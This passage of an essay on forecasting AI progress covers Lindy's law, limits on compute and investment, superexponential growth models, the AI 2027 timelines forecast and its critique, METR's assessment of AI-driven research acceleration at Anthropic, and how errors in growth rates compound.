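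Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. For a trend that is a complete mystery, he recommends "Lindy's Law", which is that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. One of his examples is that a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is likely to erupt within the hour, while one that last erupted 100,000 years ago is extremely unlikely to.

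The exact rule follows from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Let L be the total length of the trend, t its age today and u the fraction of its life that has passed, so that t = uL. The assumption means that u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least x longer if L is at least t + x. Since L = t/u, this happens when

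u ≤ t / (t + x)

The chance that a number picked evenly between 0 and 1 falls below some value is that value, so

P(the trend lasts at least x longer) = t / (t + x)

Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it lasts two more years is then 7/9, or 78%. The chance of another seven years is 50%, and of another 63 years, 10%. These probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 1, so the mean remaining life is infinite. The essay's statement that the trend should last another seven years "on average" is therefore correct only for the median.

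The choice of start date makes a large difference, as the table shows for an observer in May 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 13% |
| 2019, the start of METR's chart | 7 | 22% |
| 2023, the start of METR's 131-day trend | 3 | 40% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 | 54% |

Alexander's wording favours the last row, because the essay counts the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found that the trend sped up with the arrival of reasoning models. The rule estimates when a trend will change but not the direction of the change, so the 22% includes the chance that growth gets faster as well as the chance that it slows down.

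It is also doubtful that we observe a trend at a random moment, as the rule assumes. People pay attention to a trend once it has become impressive, which can't happen at the very beginning and may be more likely near the end. In other cases we know how far along we are. A football match lasts about 90 minutes, but one minute after kick-off the rule gives it an even chance of ending within another minute.

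A Bayesian can reach the same formula by assuming in advance that a trend is as likely to last between one and two years as between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200. This assumption leaves out how long technological trends usually last and what they depend on, so a forecaster who knows either should use that knowledge instead.

Known limits matter most for long forecasts. Under the rule, a seven-year trend has a 41% chance of lasting another ten years. If sustaining the trend required computing power to quadruple every year, it would have to grow about a millionfold over that decade. A forecaster who knows what chips cost should put the chance below 41%.

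The rule is still a useful check on vague confidence in either direction. Someone who expects AI progress to stop this year because "all exponentials end" needs a reason for choosing this year, and someone who is sure it will continue for 20 years has to explain why the rule's 26% estimate is too low.

### Solar panels, birth rates and aircraft

Alexander's other two examples of slowdowns predicted too early are solar power and birth rates. The International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook repeatedly predicted that the amount of solar capacity added each year would level off, but it kept growing. In countries with falling birth rates, United Nations demographers similarly kept predicting that the decline would slow down. For years it didn't, although it may have stopped in South Korea in 2025.

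Birth rates are an imperfect comparison because they were falling, not growing exponentially. But they can't fall below zero, so their decline had to slow eventually too, and knowing this didn't help the demographers predict when. Both groups also made the same kind of forecast year after year, so each group's errors are closer to one repeated mistake than to dozens of independent ones.

Extrapolation would have failed for the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976. Until then, the record had risen through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets and beyond. Each generation improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it, but the last had no successor, partly because nobody had enough reason to pay for one. In 1976 the trend was 73 years old, counting from the first powered flight in 1903, so the Lindy rule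 would have given a median of 73 more years of growth.

Growth in airspeed resembles growth in Ge and colleagues' model, which continues as long as new technologies replace old ones. It also shows that a lack of demand can end a trend before physical limits do. The same could happen in AI if a further tenfold increase in computing power were possible but investors didn't expect it to be profitable.

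A trend can also end on one measure and continue on another. The clock speed of computer processors stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, but chips kept getting more powerful because they did more calculations at once. Someone who correctly forecast this slowdown in clock speed would have been badly wrong to conclude that computers would stop improving.

These examples don't show how often forecasters predict a slowdown too early, because Alexander picked them to illustrate a point. The forecasts of green hydrogen and carbon capture in the 2022 tournament were wrong in the opposite direction.

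### Forecasting the inputs

A forecaster can ask what has been driving the curve and how long that can continue, instead of simply extending it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this for METR's time horizons. In its model, the horizon depends on "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

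When computing power grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into steady growth at a proportional rate. If the horizon is also a power of effective compute, then

growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast (measured in doublings per year), so does the horizon, and its doubling time becomes twice as long.

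To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute in roughly a straight line. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after a correction for inefficient training. But most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, the test covered only two families, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers don't consider the result decisive.

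They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The model's dates already look too late. The time horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026, so it needs about 3.3 more doublings to reach a working month of 160 hours. At METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days, that would happen between the middle of 2027 and the start of 2028, well before the 2029 date that assumed no slowdown. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so a jump in its growth rate can't explain why horizons started to rise faster. The constant c seems to have changed when reasoning models arrived.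 The model's prediction that slower growth in computing power would slow progress is more credible than its dates.

The model also assumes that computing power, rather than researchers' work, limits how fast algorithms improve. If AI systems could do enough of the research, algorithms might improve rapidly even with little extra computing power, and the proportional relationship would no longer hold.

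### How long computing power can keep growing

The growth of AI computing power has slowed since 2023 but is still very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The computing power of the largest data center, by contrast, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI notes that this helps companies train more capable models.

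The leading companies' spending on computing power is growing faster than the total supply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A company can grow faster than its suppliers only by taking a larger share of what they make. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold, their share would double about every two and a half years, rising from 20% to around 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow to the world's rate.

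Raising the world's growth rate would be extremely expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require this spending to more than double every year, even though each dollar buys more computing power over time. If spending doubled every year from 1%, it would exceed all of today's world output in under seven years, so such growth can't continue for long unless AI makes the economy grow far faster.

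Money could become a constraint much sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they need savings, loans or investors to cover the difference, so the trend depends more on what lenders and shareholders expect.

Larger projects also take longer to build. A company can rent a small amount of computing power almost immediately, but a new data center takes one or two years and a new advanced chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and use. Investors then wait longer to see whether one investment paid off before making the next. The paper predicted in 2025 that this would delay the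 first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

Spending has not slowed as this argument suggests. The forecast started from growth of 2.2 times a year at OpenAI, and OpenAI's president later testified that the company would triple its spending in 2026. But the longest delays come from building new chip factories, which matter at a scale no company had reached in 2025. The argument may just have been premature.

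Earlier studies of physical limits were fairly optimistic about this decade. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year, and concluded that they could reach about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That would be as big an increase over the models of 2024 as GPT-4 was over GPT-2. Electric power would probably run short first, followed by chip production.

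A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that the trends in computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue until 2030. The risks it considered most credible were a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

Based on these estimates, growth in computing power will probably slow around the end of the decade, unless AI transforms the economy first. Progress could still continue after that. Even if yearly spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips to those they already have, and newer chips would be better.

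### Data and algorithms

Data is harder to forecast because its supply depends on inventions as well as on how much text people have written. Alexander points out that researchers keep finding new ways to generate data when old sources run short, and that nobody knows how long they can continue.

Recent growth from reinforcement learning may be temporary because, like the leading companies' share of computing power, reinforcement learning's share can't rise above 100%. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, and AI companies at first spent only a small part of their computing power on it. If that part rises from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much computing power even if the total doesn't grow. After that, the share can only double once more. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted in early 2026 that growth would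 therefore return to a slower pace that year or the next. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos showed no slowdown in the first half of 2026, but the prediction runs to the end of 2027 and could still prove correct.

Algorithms have probably contributed at least as much as spending. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that in the United States in 2024 and 2025, spending on AI computing grew more than 140% a year, computing capacity more than 200%, and quality-adjusted AI output more than 2,000%. If we treat these minimums as exact, output grew 21-fold a year and capacity threefold, so the remaining factor of seven came from better algorithms and models. This split is rough because the quality adjustment depends heavily on how one prices a better answer.

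Whitfill and colleagues' model suggests that progress would slow without more computing power. In the model, experiments drive algorithmic progress. If the computing power for experiments stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving but no longer exponentially, and each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the one before. How much longer depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, which nobody has measured well.

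### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Both curve fitting and input models extend a measure that already exists. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks AI can already do at some basic level. For tasks AI can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from these tasks.

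Past forecasters often assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could specify as rules, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, which were among the most important uses by 2025.

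Erdil criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu for the same reason. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He started from the roughly 20% of work, by wages, that language models could affect, and assumed that automating would be worthwhile for 23% of it. That leaves 4.6% of the economy's work, on which he assumed cost savings of about 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better language models but not for the AI of ten years from now, because Acemoglu holds the 20% fixed.

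As an alternative, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that a system with a certain amount of computing power and data can do everything people do. By Erdil's estimates, AI companies already have as much of both as a brain uses, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one through a search of at most 10⁴⁵ operations. AI researchers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ by 2025, and Erdil expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030.

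If the search is equally likely to succeed at each further tenfold increase, it has a 16–20% chance of succeeding within those three tenfold steps, out of the 15 to 19 that remain. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets about a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the figure should be higher because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

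The calculation has much the same weakness as the Lindy rule. Both spread probability evenly over orders of magnitude because the forecaster has no better information, and their answers depend on where the range begins and ends. Erdil's range ends at a physical limit on how much computation evolution could have done, which could be far more than necessary. The result is a rough guess, but unlike a trend line, it can give some probability to abilities that haven't shown up on any benchmark yet.

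What happened in mathematics in autumn 2026 supports Erdil's main point. AI had solved none of the Millennium problems before September, and nobody could have extrapolated from that record. But we can't use the argument to predict when AI will be able to do a particular task, and AI may remain unable to do some tasks for much longer than we would expect from trends on others.

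## Growth that is faster than exponential

The doubling time in METR's trend has been shorter since 2023 than it was before. This single change may only mean that a faster exponential replaced a slower one. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Some forecasters expect this of AI because AI systems now help with the research that improves them.

### How a formula reaches infinity

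Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = k · x. For superexponential growth, we raise x to a slightly higher power:

dx/dt = k · x^(1+ε), with ε above zero

Dividing by x gives the proportional growth rate, k · x^ε, which now rises as x rises. If ε is 1, a quantity that is twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. To solve the equation, we move every x to the left and integrate from a starting value x₀ at time 0:

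x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε) = ε · k · t

As x gets larger, x^(−ε) shrinks towards zero, so the left side can never exceed x₀^(−ε). The right side keeps rising with time and gets there on a definite date:

t* = 1 / (ε · k · x₀^ε)

At that moment x is infinite. The initial growth rate is k · x₀^ε, so a quantity that starts out growing at 10% a month reaches infinity after 10 months if ε is 1, after 100 months if ε is 0.1, and never if ε is zero.

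The same thing happens with separate doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

This corresponds to an ε of about 0.15.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Growth factor | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 months |
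| 10 | 26.1 | 1,024 | 47 days |
| 20 | 35.1 | about a million | 16 days |
| 40 | 39.4 | about a trillion | 2 days |
| 100 | 39.999 | about 10³⁰ | 5 minutes |

With a fixed doubling time of 4 months, the quantity would have grown only 1,024-fold by month 40.

Nothing real goes through infinitely many doublings, so month 40 is only the date by which the rule "each doubling takes 10% less time" must have stopped working. The rule might fail in month 39 or in month 5, and we can't tell which from the algebra. It could still describe the growth well until then.

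### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The hard case for anyone who wants to dismiss such curves is a paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published in *Science* in 1960 under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a curve to estimates of world population over about two thousand years and got

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

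The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an ε of just over 1, so the percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to the population itself. The formula gives an infinite population in November 2026. The table compares the formula's predictions with later United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
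| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The forecast curve led to infinity, yet the real population was only slightly ahead of it for more than thirty years after publication, and few forecasts stay that accurate for that long.

The fit was good partly because there was a real feedback loop behind it. The economist Michael Kremer described the loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). For most of history, more people meant more inventors, their inventions produced more food, and more food meant that more people survived. (Ancient population figures are also rough guesses, so they don't test the curve very strictly.)

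The loop broke at the link between resources and births. As people became richer and better educated, and as fewer of their children died, they chose to have smaller families. Inventions kept coming, but they no longer led to more births. The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, and famine and lack of space had little to do with why there weren't more.

Anyone following the population's growth rate could have noticed in the 1970s that the formula was failing, but comparing only the totals would have shown no problem until the mid-1990s. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to rise, reaching 2.1% by 1980 and 3.7% by 2000. The actual rate in 2000 was about 1.3%.

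### The feedback loop in AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". In today's version of this idea, better AI systems do more of the research that produces the next ones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this into three steps: a more capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable.

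A standard kind of growth model shows what the chain requires. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms and L the amount of research labour, and hold computing power fixed:

dA/dt = k · L^a · A^(1−b)

Here a measures how much extra labour helps when researchers have no extra computing power for experiments, and b measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make. Suppose AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to A^c. Substituting that for L gives

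dA/dt = k · A^(1 + ac − b)

This is the equation for superexponential growth with ε = ac − b. Progress speeds up if ac is larger than b and slows down if it is smaller. For example, if a is 0.5 and c is 1, a b of 0.3 gives an explosion, while a b of 0.7 gives progress that keeps slowing. Nobody has measured these numbers well enough to say whether ac is larger than b in AI research, and the existence of a feedback loop isn't enough to settle it.

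The model also assumes that AI can do all of the work, but some tasks may be hard to automate. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast, even if the AI kept improving at its share. That would still be an enormous change, but a single jump to a higher speed. Research could speed up further only if AI took over the remaining tasks or researchers found ways to avoid them.

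### The curve in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a forecast of when a company would have a "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

The simpler of their two methods extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. Nikola Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. They disagreed much more about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which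 Lifland put at ten years of work and Jurkovic at six weeks.

We can use these central values to work out what each curve implies, leaving aside the model's later adjustments for cost, unreleased models and AI's help with research.

| Time horizon needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | never | December 2028 |

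The two requirements differ 80-fold, which makes a difference of more than two years on the exponential curve but only eight months on the superexponential one. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the question the two forecasters disagreed about most.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. The most striking objection was that the date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% cut to each later one, not on how capable AI is at the start. A Reddit user had shown this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take over 13 years on the exponential curve, but the superexponential curve fits them into the same 45 months.

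titotal also objected that the forecasters had never explained the figure of 10% and had treated it as certain. Their main empirical reason for expecting superexponential growth was that METR's doubling time had fallen from 7 months to 3.5, which a one-off switch to a faster exponential would explain equally well. They also argued that once an AI can manage month-long tasks, two-month tasks aren't much harder. The curve requires the step from one month to two to take about 40% less progress than the step from one day to two. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

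Another of the forecasters' arguments supported the opposite conclusion. They noted that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. If so, older models waited longer for release, which means the real gaps between models were longer, and progress slower, than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

The forecasters also argued that an AI better than people at everything should succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. This is a fair point, since an infinite horizon only requires a success rate that stays above the threshold however long the task is. The argument implies that the trend must eventually exceed every exponential. But that would be just as true if the speed-up began in 2045, so it's poor support for a curve that starts to bend in March 2025.

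Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors and accepted some of it, though the two still disagreed about method. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after other feedback. The revision moved its median from 2027 to 2029 and allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in their other method, which had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. In their example, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The bug had moved the median by about nine months. They also added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

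titotal seems right that the shape of the curve did much of the work and had little evidence behind it. The forecast itself has held up better than the argument for it. From March 2025 to May 2026, the superexponential curve takes the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to 2.9 hours, and the plain exponential with the same starting pace takes it to 2.2 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that May was 3.1 hours. METR's estimates are far too imprecise to separate 2.2 from 2.9, but a seven-month doubling time would have given just one hour. So the forecasters gained a lot from trusting the recent, faster trend, and the extra 10% has hardly had a test yet.

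By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had stopped relying mainly on time horizons and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. It changed partly because of two weaknesses in the old model: nobody knew what horizon would be enough, and people disagreed widely about how superexponential the trend was.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence about whether the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and internal staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

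They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Based on public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, as thezvi notes.

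METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It guessed AI's own contribution accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

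Outsiders can't check the most important steps. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR also gave reasons why the figure could overstate the speed-up. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

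The index shows steady exponential growth as a straight line, so superexponential growth would appear as a curve that keeps getting steeper. A doubling of the pace, even if real, could just be a switch to a faster exponential. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison included a hyperbola, the shape of the 1960 population curve, among its candidates, but for METR's time horizons two straight lines predicted later models best. The comparison came too early to include most of the period METR examined.

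### What a doubled pace implies about the loop

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much by working backwards from the pace of progress. Cotra had no part in the investigation and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute half of the growth and training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to a range of two to three times.

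If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling output takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the labour needed today further, and Cotra guesses that the total increase is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff gave estimates of up to 12 times in informal polls, but these lend little support to Cotra's guess because METR considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

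The calculation can support either side. A tenfold speed-up of researchers would mean AI had taken over much of their work, far more than most outsiders expected by 2026. But on the same assumptions, only a small part of that speed-up carries over to model progress. If the same is true of the next tenfold speed-up, AI's labour has to keep growing very quickly just to maintain the new pace of progress.

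Davidson finds that the evidence has strengthened some links of the chain more than others. The link from capability to research labour is much stronger than Davidson had thought, because small gains in capability have recently produced a lot of extra labour. The doubled pace also refutes the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power. But computing power could still become a limit later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. Davidson therefore strongly expects earlier automation of AI research but only moderately raises the chance of an explosion afterwards, saying it "could go either way". Full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress never accelerated further.

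### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which they reckoned was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same number, 1.72.

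It was also far outside their own expectations. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. He had also given an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. After the report, all the forecasters in the group thought the milestone would probably be reached in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

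One method extended recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, and gave July or September 2027. Another extended Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated and gave late 2027. A third extended the staff's reports of their own speed-up and gave mid-2028. These dates are close together, but the methods rely heavily on information from one company about one burst of progress, so they could easily all be wrong together.

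The earliest date, February 2027, came from the group's existing model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate and looked at what happened next. This is the right method if the model is basically sound and the world is following one of its rarer paths. But if the model's forecast was wrong because the model leaves out something important, there is no particular reason to expect the few matching futures to be right about 2027. The group listed possible reasons for the error but came to no strong conclusion.

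The result is also sensitive to the exact speed-up. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that the part above 1 more than tripled. But with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the total and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be 1.24, hardly more than in May. Both cases are within the range that METR considered unsurprising.

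### Erdil's slower forecast

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Neither of them considers the gap between their estimates very large, and 20% is still a substantial chance for such an event within about two years.

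Erdil set out much of the case for longer timelines in essays from 2025. One argument is that the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown together throughout the history of deep learning, so we can't tell from the record how much progress more research labour would bring without more computing power. In the model above, this means that *a* could be small. Erdil also argues that success at mathematics and programming is a poor guide to other abilities. People find it easy to act sensibly over long periods in unfamiliar situations, but this has been much harder to achieve in AI than reasoning. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research needs many such abilities. If so, an AI that could do all of a researcher's job could probably do most other jobs too, which makes an early explosion confined to AI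 companies less likely.

Events in 2026 have weakened some of this. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour evidently helps more than a strict bottleneck would allow. Patel has also argued that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at sums to solving a Millennium problem in about three years. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's reason, that both fields reward enormous persistence in looking for easy gains. But checking a proof takes almost no resources, whereas AI researchers often have to run a large experiment to find out whether an idea works, and this difference is central to Erdil's argument.

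Other evidence supports Erdil. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion describes, accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending. Their model suggests that ideas are getting harder to find, which would mean a larger b. OpenAI's agents still failed at about two thirds of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and Naam argues that the gap between such results and the forecasts is widening. Naam's earlier argument that there was no sign of acceleration looks much weaker after METR's report.

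The two forecasters' expectations for 2027 differ enough to be tested against events. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and can control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. The pace of progress may show whose view is more accurate sooner than those milestones do, as the growth rate did for world population. If the loop is as strong as Kokotajlo thinks, Anthropic's models should soon be improving at well over twice the old rate. If the pace instead stays near double through 2027 while AI does more and more of the research, that would suggest that harder discoveries and scarce computing power are cancelling out the extra labour.

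## Turning a trend into a range of outcomes

A forecaster who doesn't know whether AI progress will slow down, keep its pace or speed up can give each possibility a probability and work out the range of outcomes. On an exponential trend, that range is usually wider than people expect, because an error in the growth rate compounds over time.

### How a small error compounds

Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 16 hours. The table shows what the best model's time horizon would be in 24 months under three doubling times, which are close to METR's estimates for models since 2019, 2023 and 2024.

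| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Time horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 172 hours |
| 4 months | 6 | 1,024 hours |
| 3 months | 8 | 4,096 hours |

The longest doubling time is 2.3 times the shortest, but the highest forecast is 24 times the lowest. If the three cases are equally likely, the median forecast is 1,024 hours and the mean is about 1,764. The mean is higher because the fast case is 3,072 hours above the middle one, while the slow case is only 852 below it. Averaging the doubling times first gives 4.7 months and a forecast of about 565 hours, less than a third of the mean forecast.

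METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Even this interval produces a wide range after two years, from about 370 hours with the longest doubling time to about 1,810 hours with the shortest.

Over long periods, an error in the starting value affects a forecast less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon today is 32 hours instead of 16, every forecast doubles, whether it is for next month or for 2035. If the growth rate is wrong by half a doubling a year, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 2 after two years and 32 after ten.

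The gap between mean and median also widens with time. If the number of doublings follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, then

mean = median × 2^(0.35·s²)

When s is 1, the mean is 1.3 times the median. When s is 3, the mean is almost nine times the median, and only 15% of outcomes are above it. The mean is useful to someone whose gains or losses are proportional to the quantity. Few consequences of AI are proportional to the hours on METR's chart, so it makes more sense to keep the whole distribution and consider what each outcome would lead to.

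### When AI will reach a given level

We can also choose a horizon and calculate when the trend would reach it. A horizon of 2,048 hours, about a working year, is seven doublings from 16 hours. Those doublings would take 21, 28 or 49 months at the three doubling times, a much narrower range than the 24-fold one above.

The late tail can still be very long, because the wait is the number of doublings divided by the growth rate, and the growth rate could be close to zero. Suppose the central guess is three doublings a year, which gives a wait of 28 months, but one and five are also possible. Five doublings a year would shorten the wait to 17 months, and one would lengthen it to 84. Both rates differ from the central guess by two doublings a year, but the slower one changes the wait by five times as much.

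If growth might stop before AI reaches a given capability level, a sound forecast of the date it gets there assigns some probability to "never". The forecast then has no average date, but it still has a median date as long as the probability of "never" is less than half.

### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

The three doubling times above are a convenient choice, not a measured range of error. One can instead look at how far extrapolations have missed in the past, which is what Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did for the costs of technologies from transistors to beer. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

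y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock has a permanent effect, whereas a bad year around a fitted trend line is only a temporary departure.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the average change over the past m years. This can go wrong in two ways. Each future year brings a new shock with variance K², which adds up to K²τ. The estimated drift also has a variance of K²/m, and using it for τ years multiplies that by τ². Together,

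variance of the forecast error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

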